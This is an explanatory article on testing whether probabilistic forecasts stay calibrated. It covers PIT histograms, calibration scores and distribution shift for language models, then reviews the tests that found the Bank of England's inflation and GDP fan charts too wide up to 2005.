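# Testing whether language models' stated uncertainty stays calibrated after conditions change

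## What calibrated uncertainty means and how it can be lost

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. If it rains on about 30% of the days when a weather service forecasts a 30% chance of rain, those forecasts are calibrated. The idea comes from meteorology and statistics, but it applies to any numerical statement of uncertainty, such as a central bank's inflation forecast published as a spread of possible values. Large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also attach a percentage to an answer or a range to an estimate, and people act on those figures.

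Analysts can measure calibration only on past cases, but people then rely on the stated probabilities in different conditions, such as a new subject, another language, or an economy coming out of a pandemic. Macroeconomists have spent about three decades checking published forecast distributions against what then happened, and several well-regarded ones failed those checks once the economy changed. Such checks are less consistent for language models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews the public technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and finds results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures.

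### Probabilities, intervals and whole distributions

The simplest case is a probability for a yes/no outcome. Suppose a language model answers 200 questions and gives each answer a 70% chance of being right. If the model is calibrated, about 140 answers should be right. If only 110 are right, its accuracy is 55% and it is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

A forecaster can express uncertainty about a quantity as an interval. Suppose they publish a 90% interval for inflation every quarter for ten years. If the intervals are well calibrated, about 36 of the 40 outcomes should fall inside them. The share of outcomes that fall inside is called the coverage. Chance alone typically moves the count by about two in either direction, so 34 out of 40 would be only weak evidence of poor calibration.

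A density forecast gives a full probability distribution for the quantity. Central banks often draw theirs as a fan chart, with bands that widen further into the future. Calibration has to hold at every percentile. Out of 100 outcomes, about 10 should fall below the 10th percentile of their forecasts, about 25 below the 25th, and about 50 below the median.

### The probability integral transform

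To avoid checking each level separately, econometricians reduce each forecast and its outcome to one number, the probability integral transform (PIT). The PIT is the probability the forecast gave to values at or below the outcome. If the forecast for inflation is a normal distribution with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and inflation comes in at 3.28%, the PIT is 0.90, because the forecast put 90% of its probability at or below 3.28%.

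Under a correct forecast the PIT is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. To see why, write F(y) for the probability the forecast gives to outcomes up to y, and Z = F(Y) for the PIT of the outcome Y. Pick any number u between 0 and 1. Z is at most u exactly when Y is at most F⁻¹(u), the value below which the forecast placed probability u. If the forecast is correct, the chance of that is u:

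P(Z ≤ u) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = F(F⁻¹(u)) = u

That is the definition of a uniform distribution on 0 to 1. The forecasts usually differ from quarter to quarter, but each maps its outcome to a number on the same scale, so an analyst can pool forty quarters with forty different distributions in one histogram.

Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1997) also showed in *Evaluating Density Forecasts* that when the forecast is wrong, the density of the PIT at a point equals the true density of the outcome at the corresponding value divided by the density the forecast gave it. A bar of height 2 in the histogram means outcomes landed in that part of the forecast twice as often as the forecast implied.

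For forecasts one period ahead, they also proved that the joint density of all the PITs is a product of such ratios, one per period, each taken given the past. If every forecast was correct given the past, every ratio is 1, so the PITs are independent as well as uniform. Eight high PITs in a row are therefore evidence against a forecaster even if later low ones flatten the histogram. Forecasts several periods ahead are harder to judge because their periods overlap. Forecasts that share events tend to miss together, so even a perfect forecaster would produce correlated PITs.

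A U-shaped histogram, with outcomes piled up at the edges of the forecast distributions, usually means that the distributions were too narrow, while a hump in the middle means they were too wide. Pion and Vazquez (2025), in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, illustrate both with normally distributed outcomes and forecasts that have the right centre but half, or twice, the right standard deviation. Their example implies that the narrow forecasts' 90% intervals would contain only 59% of outcomes, and the wide forecasts' would contain 99.9%. Forecasts that are too high half the time and too low the other half can also produce a U shape, because they too push outcomes towards both ends.

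A slope means steady bias. The bars rise to the right when forecasts are too low, because outcomes then land high in the forecast distributions, and fall to the right when forecasts are too high. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) reverses these two labels, which does not fit the definition of the PIT.

Coverage can be read from the same histogram. If it has 20 bars, the middle 18 hold the outcomes that fell inside the central 90% interval. There are also formal tests of uniformity, but Diebold and colleagues preferred to start with the histogram because rejecting uniformity doesn't by itself show the forecaster what to fix.

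### Yes/no answers, random draws and ranks

The derivation above assumes a cumulative distribution without jumps, but the distribution for a yes/no question rises only in jumps. If "no" is coded as 0 and "yes" as 1, a forecast that gives "yes" a 70% probability has a cumulative probability of 0.3 at 0 and 1 at 1. The PIT is therefore 0.3 whenever the answer is no and 1 whenever it is yes, so the histogram has two spikes even if the 70% is exactly right. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) points out that whole-number counts have the same problem.

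The repair is to smear each spike over the gap it jumped. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, write this randomised PIT as

Z = F(Y−) + V · (F(Y) − F(Y−))

where F(Y−) is the probability the forecast gave to values strictly below the outcome, and V is a random number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. In the example a "no" becomes a random number between 0 and 0.3, and a "yes" becomes one between 0.3 and 1. If yes happens 70% of the time, 30% of the draws spread over 30% of the scale and the other 70% over the rest, and the histogram is flat. If yes happens only half the time, the left part stands at about 1.67 and the right part at 0.71, which exposes the overconfidence. The same trick handles quantities with a lump of probability at one value. For rain over tropical Africa, *Skill of global raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall* (2017)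 describes drawing a random value between 0 and the forecast probability of no rain on each dry day. The price is some added noise, which is noticeable when there are only a few dozen cases.

Sometimes the forecast distribution has no formula and is available only as a batch of samples. Weather services, for example, produce such samples by running a simulation many times from slightly different starting conditions. The analyst can then use the outcome's rank among the samples, which is one plus the number of samples below it. With nine samples, the rank runs from 1 to 10. If the outcome behaves like one more draw from the same distribution, all ten ranks are equally likely. The shapes of a rank histogram mean the same things as those of a PIT histogram. In the yes/no case, the outcome ties with many of the samples, and breaking the ties at random restores the uniform ranks.

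Ranks are easy to apply to language models, since anyone can ask a model the same question nine times, but the nine replies have to represent the range of possible outcomes. A model asked nine times for its best guess may return nearly identical numbers, with the outcome above or below all of them. Outcomes would then rank 1 or 10 too often, and part of the apparent overconfidence would come from how the analyst asked the question.

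### Getting uncertainty out of a language model

A central bank publishes its distribution. With a language model, the analyst first has to choose what to treat as one.

The most direct option is stated confidence, in which the prompt requests both an answer and the probability that it is right. This needs only one query and the model's text output. The model can also state its confidence in words ("probably", "I'm not certain"). *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) treats such hedges as a separate signal, on the ground that the human text models learn from mostly expresses doubt in words. But converting the words back into numbers is unreliable. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) found hedging phrases less well calibrated than explicit scores.

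For quantities, researchers can prompt a model for intervals or quantiles. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) built the forecasting benchmark *QuantSightBench* around stated intervals because they require a model to have a sense of scale and to keep its intervals at different confidence levels consistent with one another. An analyst can't calculate an exact PIT from a list of quantiles, but with enough of them can tell which tenth of the distribution the outcome fell in. Bracher and colleagues note that this is sufficient for a ten-bar histogram.

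A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and internally computes a probability for every candidate next token. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, though analysts often use the geometric mean instead to avoid penalizing long answers. This method takes only one query but requires access to the token probabilities. It also measures how likely a particular wording is, which may differ from the chance that the answer is right.

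Repeated sampling measures confidence as the share of a model's replies to the same question that agree. Compute grows in proportion to the number of samples, and the evaluator has to group replies that have the same meaning but different wording. The *Systematic Evaluation* found this measure steadier than a single stated confidence in most settings. When the model is nearly always right, a few stray replies can make the estimate too low.

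A model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse, and as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress, most users only ever see the text. Even for a single signal, calibration can depend on how it is measured. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models on four question-answering datasets, giving 20 settings. It kept every answer and its correctness label fixed and changed only the text placed before the answer when measuring its token probability. The score averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. It was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings with the bare question and above it in all 20 with the original prompt, so the same answers can look underconfident or overconfident depending on the prompt. Most of the models were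 small, but the prompt also affected comparisons between token and stated confidence in four larger ones, of up to 72 billion parameters. A finding that a model is calibrated is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the signal and the prompt.

### Calibrated but uninformative

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be nearly useless. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, showed this with a simulation of 10,000 rounds. In each round, the computer draws a state of the atmosphere, μ, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees μ and states the distribution from which the outcome is drawn. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always states the long-run distribution of outcomes, which is normal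 with mean 0 and variance 2.

The ideal and climatological forecasters both have flat PIT histograms, and their 90% intervals covered 90.0% and 90.7% of outcomes, respectively. They differ in sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcome. The ideal forecaster's intervals were 3.29 units wide and the climatological forecaster's were 4.65. Gneiting and colleagues concluded that a forecaster should aim for the sharpest distributions that remain calibrated.

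Unconditional calibration is calibration over all rounds together. Conditional calibration must also hold within every group of cases that someone could identify before the outcome is known. The climatological forecaster is not conditionally calibrated because it ignores μ. Its 90% interval covers 98% of outcomes when μ is 0 and 63% when μ is 2. These errors cancel over the long run, so the pooled histogram does not show them.

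Errors can cancel even when every forecast distribution is wrong. The same simulation includes a forecaster modelled on an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill. A third of this forecaster's distributions are half a unit too high, a third are half a unit too low, and a third are too wide. The cumulative distribution of the PITs still departs from uniform by at most 0.0032. Errors can also cancel over time. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, warn that a period of under-prediction followed by one of over-prediction can produce a PIT distribution that looks deceptively uniform. A pooled test can therefore miss a loss of calibration after a particular event.

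Gneiting and Resin describe an intermediate standard, auto-calibration, which requires the outcomes that follow any given forecast to have the distribution it stated. This is equivalent to a uniform randomised PIT for yes/no events but stricter for quantities. The climatological forecaster still passes, because it always gives the same forecast, which matches the long-run record. An analyst can catch the failure only by sorting the cases by information that the forecasts left out.

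### Three scores

Two language models might each answer 100 easy questions, getting 90 right, and 100 hard ones, getting 50 right. Model A, like the climatological forecaster, states 70% confidence every time. Model B states 90% on the easy questions and 50% on the hard ones.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure in machine learning. It sorts the N answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin m by its number of answers nₘ:

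ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Both models score a perfect 0. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can push its ECE towards zero just by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in each answer. ECE also depends on how the analyst draws the bins.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability pᵢ and the result yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

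Brier = (1/N) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. Model A scores 0.21, and model B scores 0.17 because it tells easy questions from hard ones. The Brier score is proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating the true probabilities. Its drawback here is that it also depends on how hard the questions are, so it can worsen when they get harder even if calibration stays intact.

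For a central interval from l to u with intended coverage 1 − α, Bracher and colleagues use the interval score:

(u − l) + (2/α) · (l − y) if y falls below l, or + (2/α) · (y − u) if y falls above u

The interval score, for which lower is better, is the interval's width plus a penalty if the outcome y falls outside it. The penalty is the distance from y to the nearest endpoint, multiplied by 2/α. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so the multiplier is 20. Suppose a 90% interval for inflation runs from 1% to 4%. If inflation turns out to be 3%, the score is the width, 3. If it turns out to be 5%, the score is 3 + 20 × 1 = 23. A more cautious interval from 0% to 6% would have scored 6 in both cases. The interval score is also proper, and it separates into a term for sharpness and a term for misses.

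### How calibration gets lost

Distribution shift is a change in the inputs, the outcomes, the relationship between them, or the model itself after the model is tested. Different kinds of shift affect calibration differently.

| What changes | Macroeconomic example | Language-model example | Must calibration break? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs (covariate shift) | Oil prices move into a range seldom seen before | Users switch from English to Swahili | No, if the forecasts were calibrated within every kind of case |
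| How often each outcome occurs (label shift) | Recessions become more common, but each looks the same in the monthly indicators | A model that checks programs for faults receives more faulty ones, with the same sorts of fault | Yes, unless someone adjusts the probabilities |
| The link from inputs to outcomes (concept shift) | The same unemployment rate now goes with higher inflation | The right answer to a question changes after training | Yes in the affected cases, though the overall average can hide it |
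| The model or its settings | A central bank replaces its forecasting model | A developer rewrites the prompt | No, but the old test no longer applies |

Suppose the inputs shift so that 80% of the questions are hard, and nothing else changes. Overall accuracy falls to 58%. Model A still states 70%, so it is overconfident by 12 points. Model B remains calibrated, because its figures were right within each group and only the sizes of the groups changed. This holds only for the kinds of question on which B was already calibrated, and real shifts often introduce new kinds. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier work by Ovadia and colleagues, who found that the calibration of classifiers degraded under shift even where accuracy partly held up. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) shows a case in which a Claude model answers questions about increasingly blurred images,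 and its confidence does not indicate whether its answers are right.

Under label shift, the mix of outcomes changes, but cases with a given outcome look just as they did before. The resulting miscalibration can be calculated exactly. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the event given any forecast are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the new overall odds to the old. Suppose the event used to happen half the time and now happens 20% of the time, so its overall odds fall from 1 to 0.25. A calibrated forecast of 70% used to mean odds of 2.33. Those odds are now 0.58, so events forecast at 70% happen about 37% of the time. Every calibrated probability other than 0 and 1 becomes wrong in this way, however good the forecaster was. Anyone who knows the new frequency can correct the forecasts by multiplying their odds by 0.25.

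This arithmetic applies to only some macroeconomic questions. It suits diagnosis, such as judging whether the economy is in recession now, where the outcome already exists and produces the evidence. In weather forecasting, today's conditions affect whether it rains tomorrow, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) calls the idea of label shift incoherent there. Forecasting inflation a year ahead seems closer to forecasting the weather. If high inflation becomes more frequent, either the conditions that cause it have changed or their effect on inflation has.

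A change in the link between inputs and outcomes is the hardest to guard against, because the inputs may look ordinary. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a model trained before 2023 that is asked which team the footballer Lionel Messi plays for. It may put most of its probability on Paris Saint-Germain, although he has since moved to Inter Miami. A forecaster whose probabilities were right for each input will be wrong wherever the link has changed if it keeps giving the same probabilities. Total coverage can still be 90% if some changes make the intervals too narrow and others make them too wide.

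A model's calibration can change with its training or prompt, even if nothing in the world changes. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that base models, which are trained only to predict text, are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that the later training that turns them into assistants harms calibration even when accuracy improves. Kim and Kang show that the wording of a prompt can be enough to reverse the sign of the error in token probabilities. A new version or prompt may also improve calibration, and the only way to find out is to test again.

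No method can keep forecasts calibrated under every possible shift, as *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) acknowledges. An analyst can still notice the loss and correct for it, but this is easier when the error is steady than when it changes. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, distinguishes a model that was always miscalibrated from one whose calibration has changed. If a model has always been 10 points overconfident, recalibration, a correction fitted on past outcomes, can subtract those 10 points. If the error changes, the correction goes out of date along with the model, and fitting a new one means waiting for new outcomes.

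## The Bank of England's fan charts to 2005: tests that found them too wide

The Bank of England used to base the width of its inflation forecasts on its own errors over the previous ten years. During the 1990s inflation became much steadier and the errors shrank, but the older, larger errors stayed in the calculation. By 2004 several outside economists had concluded that the published distributions were too wide. Elder, Kapetanios and colleagues (2005), working inside the Bank, found much the same pattern in *Assessing the MPC's fan charts*, but saw no strong case for narrower charts. Only 22 two-year inflation forecasts were available to check, so the evidence for either view was limited.

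### How the Bank built a fan

The Bank began publishing an inflation forecast in February 1993, soon after the UK adopted an inflation target. The early charts showed a central path with a shaded area that extended on each side by the average forecast error of the previous ten years. Inflation could be expected to fall within that area slightly more than half the time. Britton, Fisher and Whitley (1998) report in *The Inflation Report projections* that readers often mistook the area's edges for the limits of what could happen. In February 1996 the Bank switched to a fan chart, and in 1997 the new Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), which sets UK interest rates, took over the forecast. The charts of this period covered RPIX inflation, the annual rise in retail prices excluding mortgage interest, which had a target of 2.5%.

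The mode, width and skew determine the distribution for any future quarter. The mode is the most likely value, and comes from running the Committee's main assumptions through an economic model. The Bank measured the skew as the gap between the mean and the mode. To set it, staff took a risk that the Committee considered one-sided, ran the model again with an alternative assumption, and weighted the change in forecast inflation by the probability the Committee gave that alternative. In 1997, for example, several building societies (lenders owned by their members) became banks and paid their members windfalls. The Bank assumed that people would spend only a small part of the money in the first year, but thought spending was much more likely to be above that amount than below it.

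These numbers go into a two-piece normal distribution, which joins the left half of one bell curve to the right half of another at a common peak:

f(x) = A · exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ₁²) if x is below μ

f(x) = A · exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ₂²) if x is above μ

Here μ is the mode, σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads to its left and right, and A is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The mean is μ + √(2/π) · (σ₂ − σ₁), so it exceeds the mode when the right side is wider. The probability below the mode is σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂).

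*An Assessment of Bank of England and National Institute Inflation Forecast Uncertainties* (Wallis, 2004) lists the figures for every year-ahead forecast from August 1997 to November 2002. The November 2001 forecast had a mode of 2.06%, a mean of 2.26% and a standard deviation of 0.60 percentage points. These imply a σ₁ of about 0.47 and a σ₂ of about 0.72, so 39% of the probability lay below the mode. Inflation a year later was 2.61%. Another 34% of the probability lay between the mode and that outcome, which gives a PIT of 0.73.

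To draw the chart, staff start with two points of equal probability density, one on each side of the mode, and move them outwards until they enclose 10% of the distribution. This is the darkest band. They then add pairs of lighter bands, each pair covering another 10%, until the fan covers 90%, and leave the rest unshaded. Wallis (1999), in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, objected to centring the chart on the mode, which understates average inflation when the risks are mostly on the upside. The choice of bands doesn't affect the PIT, which is calculated from the underlying distribution.

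### The ten-year rule

To set the width of the fans, the Bank started with the spread of its forecast errors over the previous ten years. The Committee then adjusted the width if it judged that the period ahead looked more or less uncertain than those years. In February 2003, for instance, it temporarily widened the fans because of the threat of war in Iraq.

Another adjustment looks less successful. In May 2001 the Bank's mean forecast for inflation in the current quarter was 1.88%, with a standard deviation of 0.17. Inflation turned out to be 2.26%, which gave a PIT of 0.99, mainly because food prices jumped after floods and an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. That November the Bank raised the standard deviation of its current-quarter forecast to 0.30. Wallis suggests this may have been a reaction to the miss. The Bank said it made the change because inflation had been volatile from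 month to month, but Wallis points out that the fan chart shows the average over a quarter.

An estimate based on the past ten years of errors adapts slowly when the size of the errors changes. Suppose their standard deviation suddenly falls from 1.2 points to 0.4. Five years later, half the errors in the window are still from before the change. Averaging the variances gives an estimate of √((1.2² + 0.4²) / 2) = 0.89, more than twice the true value. After eight years the estimate is still 0.64. In early 1998 the Bank's window reached back to 1988, about four years before the inflation target. The estimate also lags when errors grow. If the standard deviation rises from 0.4 to 1.2, the estimate a year later is only 0.54.

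### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test checks whether a set of PITs could plausibly have come from a uniform distribution. The analyst sorts the N PITs and plots the share at or below each value. The plot is a staircase that rises by 1/N at each PIT, and under calibrated forecasts it should stay close to the 45-degree line. The statistic D is the largest vertical gap between the staircase and the line. The p-value is the chance that calibrated, independent forecasts would produce a gap at least that large, and is approximately

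p = 2 · Σᵢ (−1)ⁱ⁻¹ · exp(−2i²x²), where x = (√N + 0.12 + 0.11/√N) · D

and i runs through 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The analyst has to check the bottom of each step as well as the top. In an example with PITs of 0.35, 0.40, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.95, Elder and colleagues measure only to the top of each step and get a gap of 0.15 and a p-value of 0.9995. But just below 0.35 the staircase is still at zero, so D is 0.35 and the p-value is 0.48.

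Of Wallis's 22 year-ahead PITs, 19 (86%) are at or below 0.73, compared with the 73% expected if the fans were calibrated. This is the largest gap, so D is 0.13. The p-value is 0.80, so the test gives no reason to doubt the fans.

This is weak reassurance, because the test is poor at detecting excess width. Suppose the errors are normal and correctly centred, but every fan has twice the right standard deviation. The largest gap between the true distribution of the PITs and the line is then 0.16. With 22 independent outcomes, the test rejects calibration at the 5% level only if the gap reaches 0.28. A gap of 0.16 would be significant only with about 70 independent outcomes, which would take more than 17 years of quarterly forecasts even if none overlapped.

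### The Berkowitz test

In 2001 the econometrician Jeremy Berkowitz proposed a test that statisticians consider more powerful in small samples. It starts by converting each PIT into the value that a standard normal variable would have at that percentile. A PIT of 0.5 becomes 0, and one of 0.975 becomes 1.96. If the PITs are uniform, the converted values xₜ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The analyst then fits a model in which each value can depend on the one before:

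xₜ − m = ρ · (xₜ₋₁ − m) + εₜ

Here m is the mean, ρ is the correlation between neighbouring values and εₜ is new noise. A mean away from 0 indicates bias, a variance below 1 indicates fans that are too wide, and a non-zero ρ indicates that successive misses are related. Berkowitz's original version tests all three at once by comparing the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting values with its likelihood under a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a ρ of 0.

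This is too strict for overlapping forecasts, whose PITs are correlated anyway. Elder and colleagues therefore left ρ free and tested only the mean and variance:

LR = 2 · [log-likelihood at the best fit − log-likelihood with mean 0 and variance 1]

If the forecasts are calibrated and the sample is large, LR follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The p-value is then exp(−LR/2), and an LR above 5.99 is significant at the 5% level.

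Wallis's 22 PITs convert to values with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.72, and ρ is a little over 0.5. LR is around 4, with a p-value between 0.1 and 0.2. That isn't significant either, but it is much closer to significance than the KS test's p-value of 0.80. Elder and colleagues advise caution with these p-values, since the chi-squared approximation can be off in small samples and the overlap may not follow such a simple pattern.

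### What the Bank found

Elder and colleagues applied both tests to inflation fans published from February 1998 to November 2003, and to fans for growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the economy's total output, published from February 1998 to February 2005. They used the versions that assume interest rates follow the path financial markets expect, whereas Wallis used those that assume constant rates. A p-value of 0.05 or less counts as significant evidence against the fans. Their p-values were as follows.

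| Quarters after the current one | Inflation, KS | Inflation, Berkowitz | GDP growth, KS | GDP growth, Berkowitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
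| 8 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

The inflation fans passed at horizons of up to a year. Beyond that, the Berkowitz test rejected them at every horizon, and the KS test rejected them at six and eight quarters. These tests don't show how the fans were wrong, but counting the outcomes shows that they were too wide. Two years ahead, 18 of 22 inflation outcomes (82%) fell inside the central 50% band, where about 11 would be expected. Two-year GDP growth showed a milder version of this pattern, with 15 of 21 outcomes inside the band.

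If the errors were normal and correctly centred, a 50% band that caught 82% of outcomes would mean the fan's standard deviation was about twice what it should have been. But the Bank had already corrected much of this excess. The width of the inflation fan almost halved between 1998 and 2005, as the years of high inflation dropped out of the ten-year window. The newest two-year forecast that Elder and colleagues could check dated from May 2003, so they mostly tested wider fans that the Bank no longer published.

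### GDP growth and revised data

The GDP fans failed at short horizons for a different reason. Of roughly 30 outcomes for the current quarter, 12 were above the 98th percentile of their forecasts. Fewer than one would be expected if the fans were calibrated. Growth appeared to have been much stronger than the Bank expected.

Much of that strength appeared only in later revisions to the data. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) revises GDP for years after its first estimate, and Elder and colleagues compared the forecasts with the latest figures. For late 1998 to the end of 2000, the first estimates of annual growth were on average 1.1 percentage points lower than the figures available in 2005. The largest revisions came in September 2003, when the ONS updated its price measures for investment, exports and imports.

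A forecast of annual growth for the current quarter takes growth in the previous three quarters from published data and predicts only the current quarter's growth, so any later revision to those three quarters becomes part of the forecast error. The average error was 0.6 points, but once Elder and colleagues added the revisions to the regression, the remaining bias was 0.0, and the revisions accounted for more than three quarters of the variance of the errors. The effect was weaker at longer horizons, with the correlation between the error and the revision to growth at the start of the forecast falling from 0.80 for the current quarter to 0.20 a year ahead.

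GDP figures are revised after publication, so anyone evaluating the GDP fans has to choose which version to use, and the choice affects the result. The inflation fans didn't have this problem because RPIX is never revised. *Recent Developments In Economic Forecasting*, a summary from the National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR), describes economist Kevin Dowd's study of the GDP fans. He found them unreliable at short horizons, and more reliable at longer ones when he used the latest GDP figures instead of the first estimates. The Bank widened its short-horizon GDP fans in August 2005, so it treated revisions as part of the uncertainty a fan should cover.

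### Twenty-two forecasts but about three periods

The count of 18 out of 22 looks decisive at first. If the outcomes were independent and each had a 50% chance of landing in the band, the probability of 18 or more would be

(7,315 + 1,540 + 231 + 22 + 1) / 2²² = 9,109 / 4,194,304 ≈ 0.002

But the outcomes were not independent, because the Bank published a new two-year forecast every quarter. Elder and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who looks nine quarters ahead. Growth has been steady at 2.5%, so the forecaster predicts 2.5% each time. Then growth unforeseeably jumps to 4% and stays there. That one surprise makes all nine forecasts already made for the following quarters 1.5 points too low.

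Calm periods have the same effect. If no large shock occurs for several years, every forecast covering those years has an outcome near its centre. The 22 forecasts and their outcomes span a little over seven years, enough for only about three separate two-year periods. If the fan charts were calibrated, the probability of all three outcomes landing in the central 50% band would be 1/8, so even that result would not have been significant at the 5% level.

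Three is a strict count, because overlapping forecasts still carry some separate information. If inflation in one quarter were unrelated to inflation in the next, forecasts of the annual rate would share surprises only when they were less than four quarters apart, and six of the 22 forecasts would be independent of one another. Five out of six is close to the observed share of 82%, and the chance of five or more is 7/64, or 0.11. Inflation does persist from one quarter to the next, so the evidence was probably weaker than this calculation implies.

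Elder and colleagues also ran a simulation to show how overlap can mislead an ordinary test of bias. They generated errors with a true average of zero, each the sum of the current random shock and the previous three, and tested at the 5% level whether the average differed from zero. The standard test wrongly found bias 37% of the time with 20 errors and 33% of the time with 1,000. A larger sample barely helps because the test still uses a standard error half as large as it should be. The Newey–West correction, which allows for correlated errors, reduced the rate of false positives to 24% with 20 errors and 10% with 1,000.

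An analyst testing a language model can have the same problem without any overlap in time. If the model gives 200 intervals for prices, wages and sales in the same quarter, one surprise in the economy can push many of the outcomes in the same direction, and the test then provides less evidence than 200 independent outcomes would.

### The outside verdicts

Outside economists had reached similar conclusions before the Bank published its own tests. *Chi-squared tests of interval and density forecasts* (Wallis, 2003) reported the first evaluation of the fan charts. It found that the current-quarter inflation forecasts were well calibrated, but that the year-ahead fans spread out too quickly and overstated the risk of high inflation. *Evaluating the Bank of England Density Forecasts of Inflation* (Clements, 2004) used PIT tests and also checked the probabilities of inflation falling in ranges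 that mattered for the Bank's target. *Calibration and Resolution Diagnostics for Bank of England Density Forecasts* (Galbraith and van Norden, 2009) summarises Clements's results as showing that the forecasts for the current and next quarter seemed to fit well, while those for a year ahead overstated the probability of high inflation.

Wallis's 2004 paper extended his data from mid-2001 to the end of 2003. Of the 22 year-ahead outcomes, 15 fell in the middle half of their forecast distributions. The forecast errors had a standard deviation of 0.42 points, while the standard deviations of the forecast distributions ranged from 0.48 to 0.79. He concluded that the charts "fanned out too much". His earlier finding about upside risk had largely disappeared, though, because the first three outcomes of 2003 all fell in the top quarter of their distributions. Neighbouring PITs had a correlation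 of 0.53, so those three results were far from independent, and the earlier finding was never very secure if they could overturn it.

He also examined the inflation forecasts of NIESR, an independent research institute in London, which were much wider. In October 1996 its forecast for inflation a year ahead had a standard deviation of 2.0 points. The actual year-ahead errors had a standard deviation of 0.37, and all seven PITs were between 0.43 and 0.69. NIESR had based the width of its forecasts on errors going back to 1982, when inflation was higher and less stable. In 2002 it moved the start to 1994, and this change of window, more than anything in the new data, cut the standard deviation from 1.67 to 0.71 in one step.

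Hall and Mitchell (2004), in *“Optimal” combination of density forecasts*, did not reject the Bank's fan charts. They applied the Anderson–Darling test, a relative of the KS test that gives more weight to the ends of the distribution, to 42 year-ahead forecasts with outcomes from 1994 to mid-2004. The test statistic was 1.72 for the Bank, below the critical value of 2.5, and 3.35 for NIESR. The test doesn't account for the overlap between forecasts. This omission usually makes rejections too common, so the Bank's pass is informative. But the result covers only the year-ahead horizon, where the Bank's own tests didn't reject the fans either.

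The following year, the same economists evaluated forecasts by their Kullback–Leibler distance from the true distribution (Mitchell and Hall, 2005, *Evaluating, Comparing and Combining Density Forecasts Using the KLIC*). This distance is the average of how much more probability the true distribution gave to what happened than the forecast did. Mitchell and Hall showed that evaluating forecasts this way is equivalent to the Berkowitz test. Elder and colleagues list the two, with Clements and Wallis, among those who had pointed out that outcomes were closer to the centre of the fans than the charts implied.

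Dowd was the most critical. Dowd (2004), in *Too Good to be True?*, examined the probability the Bank's model gave to inflation leaving a given target range, and concluded that the model overstated inflation risk. In *Backtesting the RPIX inflation fan charts*, he tried three ways of handling the overlap. One ignored it, one used the same simple correlation between neighbouring values as the Bank, and one let shocks affect a fixed number of consecutive forecasts. He found serious problems with the charts under all three, and the worst were at long horizons. The result therefore doesn't depend on how one models the overlap, but it comes from a single short stretch of history. Most of these economists tested the same outcomes, so their agreement adds less evidence than the number of papers suggests.

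All of these studies tested calibration. Galbraith and van Norden also tested whether the forecasts distinguished likely events from unlikely ones, using the forecast probabilities that inflation would be at or below target and that GDP growth would be below 2.5%. On data up to mid-2008, the inflation forecasts did so up to about a year ahead. The GDP forecasts did so hardly at all beyond one quarter, and changing the width of the fans would not have helped.

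### Would the calm last?

By 2005 the two sides mostly agreed that outcomes had been closer to the centre than the fans implied, but they disagreed about what the Bank should do next. Wallis argued that both the Bank and NIESR were looking too far back, into periods with very different monetary policy. The Bank had noticed in August 2000 that outcomes were clustering near the centre, but it hadn't reduced its measure of uncertainty. Wallis accepted a point from Adrian Pagan, who had reviewed the Bank's forecasting in 2003, that the right response depended on whether the fall in volatility was temporary or permanent. He thought the fall was permanent enough for forecasts of no more than two years.

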